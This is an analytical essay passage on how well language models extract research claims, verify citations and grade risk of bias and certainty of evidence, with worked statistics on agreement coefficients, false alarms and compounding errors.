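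Some developers avoid the problem by requiring less of the extracted claims. *Structurally-bounded Agentic Graph Exploration for Evidence-Grounded Scholarly DeepSearch* (Hazra, Layek and colleagues, 2026) describes CRASE, a search tool tested on about 500,000 AI papers. For each paper it considers, CRASE has a model write four or five claims from the title, abstract and introduction. A second model scores whether the claims of a cited paper support those of the paper that cites it. If a paper makes five claims and a reference supports two, the link scores 0.4. CRASE drops links that score zero and uses the rest to rank papers.

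This is a sensible way to find relevant papers, which is its intended purpose, but it would be a poor way to fill a claim database. Authors usually put their main message in the abstract and introduction, and leave the exceptions, failed runs and exact conditions for the results and appendices.

### Summaries that go further than the study

Peters and Chin-Yee measured how often models turn a limited finding into a broader one. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, covering 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They counted a text as broad if its results included at least one of the following:

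- a statement about a whole category instead of the people studied, such as "parental warmth is protective";
- a result in the present tense instead of the past;
- a recommendation instead of a description.

They tested the newer models in March 2025 on the 100 medical abstracts. Of the original abstracts, 20 were already broad by this definition.

| Model | Broad summaries out of 100, simple request | Broad summaries out of 100, request to avoid inaccuracies |
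|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that this might resemble how people think of a pink elephant when told not to, but they did not test the idea. Lowering the temperature worked better, with the odds of a broad summary 76% lower at zero than at 0.7.

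These figures probably exaggerate how often a reader would be misled. The researchers compared each summary with the original and did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader wording. The count also depends heavily on tense. For the four older models, the number of summaries that became broader equals, in every condition, the number that changed from past to present tense. In one example, investigators wrote that coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of one kind, and ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. That counts as an overgeneralisation, just as calling dulaglutide safe does, but it is a much smaller change.

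The comparison with human writers is harder to dismiss, because the same definition applied to both. For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, in which specialists describe new research for other doctors. These summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a summary being broad were nearly five times as high for GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for the specialists. The researchers did not include Claude in this comparison, although its summaries of the abstracts had stayed closest to the originals. The models might also have compared better with press officers, who have a reason to exaggerate.

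Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to do worse than older ones. With the simple request, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 14 more broad summaries than there were broad medical abstracts, GPT-4 Turbo 30 more and ChatGPT-4o 45 more, but ChatGPT-4.5 produced only 21 more. These results are too irregular to use for predicting how the models of late 2026 would do.

*Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how laypeople, scientists and models, including some newer ones such as DeepSeek-V3.1, interpret general statements about research findings. It does not repeat the test of summaries, but it warns that chatbots may summarise findings in ways the scientists responsible would consider too broad. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings by citing related findings or an established consensus. That can be reasonable when someone asks whether a statement is true, but it would be a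 fault in a claim record, even if the model were right, because the record should contain what this one paper found.

Recording a claim's population, comparison and period in separate fields should give some protection against losing them, because a missing condition leaves a visible blank, which it would not in a one-sentence summary.

### How a model grades support

Support graders usually choose among the labels "supports", "contradicts" and "not enough information". SciFact, a dataset from 2020, established this format for scientific papers. Experts wrote the claims, labelled abstracts as supporting or contradicting them, and marked the sentences that justified each label. Researchers still use SciFact, but high scores on it warrant some caution because *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (Kumar, 2026) found a flaw in the dataset's structure that inflates the scores of models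 trained and tested on it.

*Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combined SciFact with four other medical datasets, for a total of 14,274 claim-article pairs. The large models tested, from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-5, all had average accuracies between 71.7% and 73.6%. Because these models differ so much in ability, the test may be limiting their scores.

Jin and colleagues trained two small models for the task that scored about as well as GPT-5, then examined 200 of the models' errors. In 139 of them, either the model's answer was acceptable or the claim was badly written. If the same share held for all errors, the true error rate would be about 8% rather than the measured 27%. That estimate is rough and probably too low, because the researchers did not recheck the answers that had counted as correct.

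One of the disputed claims was that four treatments reduce the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. The cited article covered two of them. The model's label was "partial agreement" and the reference label was neutral, and either is defensible. People find such cases hard too. When three annotators with biomedical training labelled 100 other pairs, each matched the group's later consensus on only 73 to 78 of them.

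Splitting the claim into four, one for each treatment, would have removed the difficulty. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* applies the same idea to chatbot answers, breaking them into single facts and then checking each fact against source documents.

But short claims can leave out conditions. "Dulaglutide improved blood sugar control" would probably get the label "supports", since everything in it is also in the investigators' sentence. The label would be correct even though the claim omits the dose, comparison group and period. Support grading detects claims that go beyond the passage, but it is much less likely to detect a missing condition, and it can't detect a claim that the extractor never recorded.

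### What happens when the source is a full paper

Jin and colleagues gave their models only titles and abstracts. When the source is longer, the system often searches for relevant passages first and shows the model only those. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) used this method to check what three OpenAI models had written when assessing the risk of bias in 97 clinical trials.

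Their program cut each trial report into overlapping pieces of 1,400 characters. It ranked the pieces by the words they shared with the question and the model's answer, then passed the top five to GPT-5. GPT-5 chose one of four labels (supported, contradicted, not found or out of scope) and quoted the text it relied on. It found support for 60% to 65% of the outputs, depending on which model wrote them.

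Not all of the remaining 35% to 40% were invented. "Not found" can mean that the report lacks the information or that the search missed the right passage. When Liang and colleagues passed on only one piece of text instead of five, the support rate fell substantially, even though the outputs were the same. Some correct answers also have no supporting passage. If a report omits how the investigators concealed the treatment groups, a model can correctly answer that there is no information, but no sentence in the report will confirm it.

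The results also depended on the grader. GPT-3.5, a much older model, labelled far more items "out of scope" than GPT-5, the original grader. GPT-5 was also one of the three models tested, and its outputs had the highest support rate, at 64.3%. The lead was small, and some of it could come from a grader's bias towards its own style of explanation.

Many current models can read a whole paper at once, so a claim database could skip the search when it checks a record against a single source. It would still need to search for other papers that contradict the claim.

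### A real quotation may not support the claim

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an October 2026 article about health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the intended use. The third is a matter for evidence grading. A program can answer the first by looking up the source, and it can check a quotation by searching for the exact words, but neither check shows whether the source supports the claim.

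In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) gave three models the abstracts of 200 cancer trials and asked whether each trial accepted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease (cancer that has spread) or both. The models had to back each answer with a quotation, and a program checked that the quoted words appeared in the abstract. A second model then saw only the answer and the quotation, and judged whether the quotation supported the answer. The three models took turns as judge.

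| Model | Quotations that matched the abstract exactly | Answers that the judges considered supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 74% to 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97% | 67% to 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 48% to 59% |

Almost every quotation was real, but many did not justify the answer. Gemini gave the most accurate answers of the three but the least convincing quotations, so it must often have given the right answer with the wrong evidence. The judges may also have been too strict, since they could not see the rest of the abstract. Their verdicts were still useful, because Claude's score (F1 averaged across the possible answers) rose from 0.78 to between 0.86 and 0.92 when the researchers kept only the answers that a judge considered supported.

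A quotation can also support a claim that the rest of the paper contradicts. When two people labelled these trials by hand, they disagreed on nine. In seven of them, the abstract mentioned only metastatic disease, but the full text showed that patients with localised disease could join too. Records based on those abstracts alone would have been wrong about who could join, even with exact, relevant quotations.

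Jin and colleagues found a more extreme case when they asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 to answer 40 medical questions and cite articles by their number in PubMed, a database of medical papers. Every number belonged to a real article, but one of the researchers' small models classified 96% of GPT-4o's claims and 86% of GPT-5's as unsupported by the article cited. For example, GPT-5 cited a paper on imaging in keyhole surgery for a claim about skin moisturisers. With ordinary reference styles, some citations matched no article, and roughly half of those that matched one didn't support the claim.

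Models that can search the web should do better, because they can open a page before citing it. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Their system, SourceCheckup, splits each answer into statements and has a model judge whether the cited source supports each one. This produced about 58,000 pairs of statement and source. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of the answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. The preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2024), reports that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with those of a panel of doctors 88% of the time.

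The 50% to 90% figure is for whole answers, so it is higher than the failure rate for single statements. If an answer contains ten statements and each independently has a 95% chance of being supported, the chance that all ten are supported is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so about 40% of such answers would contain at least one unsupported statement. A claim database stores each link separately, so the rate for single statements is more relevant to it.

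Differences like this make it hard to compare support graders across studies. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2026) surveys research on linking model output to evidence and describes inconsistent terms, isolated evaluations and a lack of shared benchmarks.

### How often do people misquote their sources?

People also cite papers that do not support what they write. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies in which researchers had checked about 32,000 citations against the original sources. It estimates that 16.9% were wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). About half of the errors were major, which usually means that the source did not back the claim at all. One article, for example, stated that short-term memory remains intact in a certain brain disorder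 and cited sources that never mentioned the disorder. Minor errors included a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

The 16.9% includes second-hand citations, where the cited paper took the claim from another source. These made up an estimated 5.3% of citations in the 18 studies that reported them. Many of the studies count them as errors because the reader doesn't find the original evidence and can't see how the claim may have changed between papers. An extractor that records claims from introductions would copy these second-hand citations into the database.

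The estimated error rate depends on how researchers count citations. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) reported a rate of 25.4%, which the same pair recalculated as 17.0% ten years later. Several of the original studies gave only the number of references, but authors often cite a reference more than once, so the newer calculation estimates the number of separate citations. The rate is high by either method, and Baethge and Jergas found no sign that it had changed since the 1980s.

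Invented sources are much rarer. Researchers who audited 97.1 million references in biomedical papers published since 2023 found 4,046 that did not exist, according to Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026). That is about one in 24,000, although the rate grew more than twelvefold over the period. A database that checked only whether its sources exist would therefore miss nearly all the bad citations in human writing.

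By these figures, a claim database with 10% of its links unsupported would still have a lower error rate than the average medical paper. But a reader of one paper meets only a handful of misquotations, while a user who searches the database for every result on a question may get dozens of unsupported links at once.

### Why a good checker raises so many false alarms

How useful a checker is depends on how common bad links are, as well as on how often it is right. Suppose, for illustration, that a database has 10,000 links between claims and sources, that 10% of them are unsupported, and that a checker catches 85% of the bad links and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones.

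- Of the 1,000 bad links, it flags 850 and misses 150.
- Of the 9,000 good links, it flags 900 and passes 8,100.

The checker flags 1,750 links, slightly more than half of them wrongly. Its overall accuracy is (850 + 8,100)/10,000, or 89.5%, which is close to GPT-4's 88% agreement with the doctors but below the 90% a checker would score by approving every link.

The same checker gives very different results on cleaner or dirtier databases:

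| Unsupported links | True alarms | False alarms | Bad links missed | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 170 | 980 | 30 | 15% |
| 10% | 850 | 900 | 150 | 49% |
| 17% (about the human rate) | 1,445 | 830 | 255 | 64% |

The checker still saves a lot of work. If a person needs two minutes per link, reading the 1,750 flagged ones takes about 58 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000. If that person makes no mistakes, the share of bad links falls from 10% to 1.5%. Deleting every flagged link without a human check would remove more good links (900) than bad ones (850).

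Jin and colleagues ran this kind of check on real medical guidelines. They took about 57,000 statements with a single citation from 6,152 guideline articles and had one of their small models compare each statement with the title and abstract of the cited source. The model flagged about 2,700 pairs, or 5%, as contradictions. Two reviewers examined 100 of these and confirmed 32. They attributed the rest to causes such as badly worded claims, details that appeared only in the full text, and mistakes by the model.

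Seventeen of the 32 confirmed errors concerned whether a treatment works. In one, a guideline stated that exercise before knee replacement improved patients' physical function twelve weeks after surgery, but the small pilot trial it cited found no lasting benefit in those twelve weeks. The model also labelled about 40% of all pairs neutral, meaning that it found neither support nor contradiction. The reviewers sampled none of these, so the audit does not estimate how many were unsupported citations.

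## Can a model grade how strong the evidence is?

A claim record can copy a trial's result exactly and quote the right passage even when the trial is badly flawed. Evidence grading is meant to catch such flaws. A grader rates the risk of bias in each study, then rates the certainty of all the evidence on the question, usually with GRADE.

Most tests of models cover only the first step, and their results seem to contradict each other. Some researchers found that models agreed with human graders little more than chance would predict, while others report a coefficient of 0.98 out of 1. The human graders also often disagreed with each other, so it is hard to say what the correct grade is.

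### What a grader has to infer

Cochrane's current tool for randomised trials is RoB 2, released in 2019 to replace RoB 1. The grader answers a series of "signalling questions" with yes, probably yes, probably no, no or no information. An algorithm uses the answers to rate each of the five sources of bias listed earlier, which the tool calls domains, as low risk, some concerns or high risk. If any domain is high risk, the whole trial is rated high risk.

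Each domain can require information that investigators often leave out of their report.

- **Randomisation.** Could anyone have foreseen which group the next patient would join? Investigators may write only that they randomised the patients.
- **Departures from the planned treatment.** Did patients or doctors change the treatment because they knew who was getting what, and did the analysis allow for it?
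- **Missing outcome data.** Did people drop out because of how they were doing? A report usually gives the number who left, but not always their reasons.
- **Measurement of the outcome.** Could the person judging the outcome have known the treatment, and would that have changed the judgement?
- **Choice of reported result.** Did the investigators pick the best of several analyses? To find out, the grader needs the plan they wrote beforehand, which is usually in a separate document.

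People use background knowledge to fill gaps in a trial report. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3-mini-high with Cochrane reviewers on 29 trials. When a report mentioned "centralized randomization", the reviewers inferred that nobody at the clinic could have foreseen the next assignment. The model tended to look for the usual term, "allocation concealment", and gave a rating of "some concerns" when it was missing. In 55 of the 74 disagreements, the model had found the same facts as the reviewers but judged them differently. The other 19 came from differences in extraction, so perfect extraction would have removed about a quarter of them.

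Human reviewers can also be too generous in what they infer. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a Cochrane review in which the reviewers accepted a trial's randomisation, although the report gave no details, because an experienced investigator had run the trial. They reasoned that the details "were likely omitted for word-count purposes". That may well be true, but nobody can check it against the report.

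### How closely do models match human graders?

*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) compares three sets of ratings for 50 trials, each from a different meta-analysis. The first set came from the original reviews, the second from a new panel of three people who had not seen those ratings, and the third from OpenAI's o3, which received each paper as a PDF in spring 2025. The table shows kappa for each pair of sets, with half credit for ratings one level apart.

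| Domain | o3 and panel | Original authors and panel | o3 and original authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Departures from treatment | 0.03 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| Missing data | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Measurement | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Choice of result | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Overall rating | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Median | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

o3's median agreement with the panel was slightly higher than the original authors', but the original authors were closer to the panel on the overall rating, which is what most readers would look at. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so 50 trials are too few to tell which matches the panel better.

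o3 was also the strictest grader. It rated 17 trials as high risk, compared with 11 for the panel and 6 for the original authors, and the panel agreed with only 5 of its 17. The instructions probably caused some of this strictness. They told o3 to rely on reported information and not to speculate, while the panel looked up the trials' entries in public registries. o3 could search the web, but that doesn't mean it found the entries.

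Several other groups have run similar tests:

- Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, tested four models on 200 trials, using RoB 1 for half and RoB 2 for the rest.
- Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, gave GPT-4o only the methods sections of 75 trials.
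- Huang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 40 trials and compared its ratings with those of Cochrane and of their own three reviewers.
- Liang and colleagues, who checked whether trial reports backed up the models' explanations, also compared the models' ratings with Cochrane's.
- The researchers behind otto-SR, the automated review system in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, tested it on 345 studies from 12 reviews.

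| Test | Model | Tool | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyrhi and colleagues | o3, DeepSeek v3, Grok 3, Gemini Flash 2.0 | RoB 1 | Kappa 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | The same four | RoB 2 | Kappa 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Rose and colleagues | GPT-4o | RoB 1 | Kappa 0.22 (51% of trials) |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | RoB 2 | 50% to 75% by domain with Cochrane, 55% to 94% with their own reviewers |
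| Liang and colleagues | GPT-5 | RoB 2 | Kappa 0.78 |
| otto-SR | Several models together | RoB 2 | Gwet's AC2 0.98 |

Models can also be too lenient. GPT-4o rated 12 of the 53 trials that Cochrane reviewers considered high risk as low risk. A likely reason is that it saw only the methods sections, and problems such as missing patients usually appear in the results.

### Why 90% agreement can score below zero

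Some of the contradiction comes from the choice of statistic. Suppose two raters judge 100 trials as low or high risk. Both rate 90 of them low. They disagree on the other ten, with each rater rating five high that the other rates low.

| | Second rater: low | Second rater: high |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: low | 90 | 5 |
| First rater: high | 5 | 0 |

They agree on 90% of the trials. Each says "low" 95% of the time, so kappa puts their chance agreement at 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Their actual agreement is slightly lower than that, and kappa comes out negative:

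kappa = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative called AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, it multiplies the average share of "low" ratings by the share of "high" ratings and doubles the result, which gives 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. The rest of the formula is the same:

AC1 = (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89

AC1 is based on the assumption that raters agree by luck mainly on trials that are hard to rate, and that few trials are hard to rate when nearly all get the same label. Kappa attributes more of the agreement to luck when each rater says "low" more often. Both approaches are defensible, but they suit different purposes. If most of the trials really are sound, the raters are right about most of them, and kappa's score of −0.05 is too harsh. But the raters never agreed that any trial was high-risk,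 so AC1's score of 0.89 wouldn't help a reader who wants to find the flawed ones.

AC2 is a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses on a scale with several levels. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated studies of the health effects of PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Its ratings exactly matched the reference in 64.5% of cases. Human raters matched the reference in 87.5% to 91.4% of cases. The model's ratings had a kappa of 0.20 and an AC2 of 0.88, so a report giving only one coefficient could make the model look poor or excellent.

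A model can have a high agreement coefficient and still be the worst at finding flawed trials. On the RoB 2 trials that Nyrhi and colleagues used, Gemini Flash 2.0 had the highest AC2 of the four models (0.45) but identified only 5% of the high-risk trials. o3 identified 55% but had the lowest AC2 (0.17), because it also raised concerns about many trials that the reviewers had rated low-risk.

However, the choice of statistic can't explain otto-SR's 0.98. An AC2 that high means that disagreements, weighted by their size, came to at most 2% of the ratings. If a one-level miss counts as half a disagreement, at most 4% of the ratings can have been one level off. In the test by Gandhi and colleagues, the AC2 between o3 and the panel was 0.33 for the overall rating. Both results use the same type of coefficient, so most of the difference must come from the tests themselves.

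### Different tools, trials and reference standards

Changing only the human ratings used as the reference standard can change a model's score by 20 percentage points. When Claude rated the choice of reported result, it agreed with Huang and colleagues' reviewers 94% of the time, but with Cochrane's reviewers only 74% of the time on the same trials. The researchers had refined Claude's instructions using six other trials that their reviewers had rated, so Claude was partly learning that team's conventions. Their reviewers, like Claude, had also read only the main text of each paper, whereas Cochrane's could use protocols and supplements.

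otto-SR's reference standard came from blinded adjudication of the original reviews' ratings, as in its test of data extraction. With ratings, adjudication may favour the machine when two answers are both defensible. If a judge has to choose between "low" and "some concerns" for a vague report, a well-argued machine rating can replace the original one, and the disagreement disappears from the score. Even so, otto-SR scored only 0.74 on QUADAS-2, a tool for studies of diagnostic tests, so adjudication doesn't guarantee a nearly perfect result.

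All 97 trials in the test by Liang and colleagues came from a single Cochrane review of mental health programmes run by community workers. One team had rated them all, so the test covered only one set of rating conventions and one type of study. When the researchers merged the rating levels into two, even the much older GPT-3.5 matched 97% of the overall ratings, which suggests that the overall ratings in that review were fairly easy to predict. GPT-5's kappa was 0.78, but it was lower on two of the domains, at 0.31 for the measurement of outcomes and 0.43 for the choice of reported result.

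Simpler tools usually produce higher agreement. *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2024), an early success that reviewers often cite, reported accuracies above 85%, but it used a modified version of the older Cochrane tool that relies more on explicit statements in the text. *Can AI assess literature like experts?* also found the closest agreement on tools with well-defined criteria for each answer. Within a single tool, some questions are easier than others. In *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies*, three models scored 1,423 articles, and their agreement with people ranged from 0.24 to 0.81 depending on the part of the form. It was generally lowest for sampling, data analysis and evidence that the measurements were valid.

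Researchers can also simplify the scale after grading. In *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality*, kappa for individual checklist items was at most 0.43 on a four-point scale, but rose as high as 0.76 when the researchers reduced the answers to yes or no. But merging answers also raises the agreement expected by chance, so a rise in raw agreement can overstate the improvement. When Rose and colleagues merged "unclear" with "high", GPT-4o's agreement with people rose from 51% to 71%, while the agreement expected by chance rose from 37% to 62%, so kappa barely changed, from 0.215 to 0.223.

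Most of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and the newest full-sized one was GPT-5, from August 2025. Stronger models would probably do better at the parts that need careful reading. When Liang and colleagues limited GPT-5 to minimal reasoning, its accuracy on a two-level scale fell from 89.5% to 77.7%. But when two groups of reviewers disagree, even a stronger model can't match both.

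### Grading a whole body of evidence

Applying GRADE requires more than reading each paper carefully, because most of its reasons for lowering a grade concern the studies as a group.

The best-known early attempt to automate all of this was EvidenceGRADEr, a machine-learning system that Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues described in *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* (2023). They trained and tested it on 13,440 graded bodies of evidence from 2,252 Cochrane reviews. The system had to predict which of the five reasons for lowering a grade the reviewers had given. Its seemingly good results on two of the five are unimpressive compared with those of a program that always answers "risk of bias and imprecision".

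| Reason for lowering the grade | F1 of the constant answer | F1 of EvidenceGRADEr |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Imprecision | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Indirectness | 0 | 0.41 |
| Publication bias | 0 | 0.39 |
| Inconsistency | 0 | 0.31 |

Reviewers downgrade evidence for risk of bias and imprecision so often that guessing those two reasons every time works almost as well as EvidenceGRADEr, a trained system. EvidenceGRADEr improved more on guessing for the three rarer reasons, but it was still wrong about them more often than not. It named exactly the right set of reasons for 29% of the bodies of evidence. Its F1 for the final grade was about 0.5 on the four levels and 0.74 when the researchers merged them into two.

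Those scores may also be higher than the system would get in normal use, because EvidenceGRADEr's input included the reviews' abstracts and conclusions, which reviewers normally finish after grading the evidence. Without any text, its F1 fell from 0.41 to 0.24 for indirectness and from 0.39 to 0.19 for publication bias.

*Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) describes URSE, a tool that replaces some of the judgement with quantities that a program can count. It uses the number of participants, the risk of bias, the quality of the review and I², a statistic for how much the studies' results differ beyond what chance would produce. On 115 Cochrane reviews, its grades matched the human grades 63.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. Its accuracy on the four components was 97%, 73%, 98% and 90%. If errors in the components were independent, all four would be right about 62% of the time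 (0.97 × 0.73 × 0.98 × 0.90), which is close to the accuracy of the final grade. Inputs that are each mostly correct can therefore still produce a wrong grade more than a third of the time.

A database could skip all these steps and ask a model to grade a claim directly. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested this with 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models were given one-sentence medical claims without any studies, and their stated grades were no better than chance. A simple statistical program that read the models' internal activations did somewhat better, scoring about 72 on a scale where 50 is guessing. However, it relied mostly on the wording of the claims, and its performance did not carry over to other topics or grading schemes.

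The result is weaker evidence about the models than it seems. About 96% of the claims came from single trials, and their grades came from an automatic risk-of-bias score that Tayebi Arasteh divided into three bands. Even an expert could hardly guess a trial's band from one sentence. Still, a grade based only on a claim's wording would be of little use in a claim database.

### Fixed rules or free judgement?

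Developers can have a model grade the evidence directly, or they can have it answer narrow questions and use fixed rules to turn the answers into a grade. Huang and colleagues compared both approaches using the same set of Claude's answers. For trials assessed for the effect of actually following the treatment, Claude's own ratings of the risk of bias from departures from treatment matched the reviewers' 55% of the time. Applying the RoB 2 algorithm to Claude's answers to the signalling questions raised the match rate to 95%, because some of Claude's ratings had contradicted its answers.

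The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the reviewers had rated 19 of those 20 trials as high risk. A program that gave every trial that rating would also have scored 95%. On the other 20 trials, where the ratings varied more, the algorithm raised agreement in the same domain only from 65% to 67.5%. Rules can correct slips in logic but not a wrong answer to one of the questions.

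People make logical errors too. For a 2012 trial in Gandhi and colleagues' sample, the original reviewers are recorded as rating one domain high risk but the whole trial low risk, which RoB 2 does not allow. A program that applied the rules would have prevented or at least flagged this.

Rules are also more consistent. When Nyrhi and colleagues repeated their RoB 2 assessments with the same models, kappa between the two rounds was only 0.34 to 0.52. Fixed rules always turn the same answers into the same grade, and a reader who disagrees with a grade can find the step that produced it.

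The GRADE Working Group based its official tool, GRADErater, on decision rules and plans to add generative AI later. Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026, *AI-enabled GRADE*) wrote the rules for each GRADE domain from official guidance and had GRADE experts validate them. The tool's principles include transparency and human oversight. A first version is online, and the group is evaluating its rules and interface before seeking formal approval.

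The main objection to rules is that someone has to choose the thresholds, and the right threshold depends on the question. Suppose a meta-analysis finds that a treatment prevents 3 infections per 100 people, with a confidence interval from 1 to 5. If the question is whether the treatment has any effect, the whole interval is above zero, so the grader has no reason to lower the rating for imprecision. But suppose the treatment is so unpleasant that patients would accept it only if it prevented at least 2 infections per 100. The interval now includes effects too small to matter, so the grader should lower the rating even though the data are the same.

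Gordon Guyatt, one of the creators of GRADE, argues in *GRADE Meets AI* (2026) that choices like this one need a person, because AI can't yet replace judgement that depends on context. His group is developing an AI tool for rating certainty, but found that reviewers must themselves specify the original question, the source for patients' baseline risk, the smallest effect that matters for each outcome, and the threshold at which biased studies should lower the grade. He wants the AI to justify its key decisions so that a person can check them, and describes the goal as "AI facilitated rather than AI taking over".

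Guyatt and the developers of GRADErater therefore disagree less than the contrast between rules and judgement suggests. Both want a person in charge and a grade that others can trace. It is still unclear how much of the judgement people can write down beforehand. A threshold for the smallest important effect is easy to write down once someone has chosen it. Writing a rule for every phrase that implies proper randomisation is much harder, and a language model's flexibility should help with that. It would be sensible for people to set the thresholds, a model to answer the narrow questions with quotations, and a program to combine the answers. Huang and colleagues found that Claude gave the same answer as their reviewers on 83% of the signalling questions. Claude took about two minutes per trial, compared with more than half an hour for a person.

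People still have to supervise these tools. *Automated tools for evidence quality assessment* (2026), a review of studies up to February 2025, identified 12 tools, half of which were experimental and needed human oversight.

### What does "accurate" mean when experts disagree?

In the test by Gandhi and colleagues, the panel's overall ratings matched those of the original reviewers on only 54% of the trials. Even the panel's own members, who worked from the same guidance, agreed on the overall rating for only 70% of trials before discussion (kappa 0.56). Accuracy scores usually treat one group's ratings as the truth, so a model can be marked wrong for giving the same rating as other competent people.

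Graders often disagree elsewhere too. Rose and colleagues cite earlier studies in which human graders agreed on risk of bias 16% to 81% of the time. Šuster and colleagues describe agreement between people using GRADE as fair to substantial, depending on their experience. Graders are most consistent about risk of bias and imprecision, while indirectness requires the most judgement.

Some of this disagreement is about conventions, which a team can settle in advance. *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models* (Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which agreement on the overall RoB 2 rating was below chance at first (kappa −0.15). After the raters received written instructions for their topic, kappa rose to 0.42 for the last 11 studies. Vidor and colleagues instead used ROBUST-RCT, a new and simpler tool. In a sample of only nine trials, three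 medical students using it reached a kappa of 0.49, and four models scored AC2s of 0.46 to 0.69 against the students' consensus.

When a team has written down its conventions, one useful measure of a model's accuracy is whether it follows them as well as a trained team member does. The fair comparison is with how well team members agree with each other. By this standard, the low scores on RoB 2 look less like a failure of the models alone. Nyrhi and colleagues put typical kappa between human reviewers at 0.15 to 0.20, not far above the models' 0.06 to 0.13. But a model that matched the human reviewers' kappa would still be as inconsistent as they are.

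A claim database should therefore show who or what assigned a rating such as "high risk of bias", under which rules, and which answers led to it, so that users with other standards can work out a different rating. A database of AI safety research would also need its own assessment questions, since RoB 2's are about patients and treatments.

Agreement still doesn't show that the grades are right. As Vidor and colleagues point out, raters can agree more without getting better at detecting bias. A more demanding test is whether the grades predict anything. Trials with poor randomisation tend to report exaggerated effects, so the trials that a model rates as high risk should, on average, show larger effects than similar trials that it rates as low risk. Later, larger trials should also contradict the high-risk trials more often. None of these studies tested either prediction.

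Even a perfect grader would sometimes give a high rating to a claim that turns out to be false, so a database should store the grade separately from any label for whether the claim is true. The claims that Tayebi Arasteh collected include 395 once-standard medical practices that randomised trials later overturned. Nearly all of them are labelled as having had strong evidence before then. Researchers had catalogued these practices because they failed, so the list doesn't show how often strong evidence misleads.

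## How do errors spread from single records to conclusions?

Most conclusions rest on several claim records, and one wrong record can invalidate a conclusion. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how often a conclusion rests on at least one wrong record. Whether the error changes the conclusion depends on the kind of error and how many other records share it.

### Small error rates add up

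Suppose each record has a 93% chance of being correct, which is about otto-SR's accuracy on medical data, and errors are independent. The chance that ten records are all correct is 0.93^10, or 48%. Many of the errors would be trivial, such as a rounded age. But even if only 2.5% of records had a major error, 22% of conclusions drawn from ten records would depend on at least one such record (1 − 0.975^10).

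| Records behind the conclusion | Chance that all are right, if 7% have an error | Chance of at least one major error, if 2.5% have one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 12% |
| 10 | 48% | 22% |
| 20 | 23% | 40% |
| 50 | 3% | 72% |

These figures would be worse if the 93% applied to single numbers. A simple trial's result consists of four numbers, the infections and the total number of people in each of two groups, so a meta-analysis of ten trials needs 40. The chance that all 40 are right would be about 5%.

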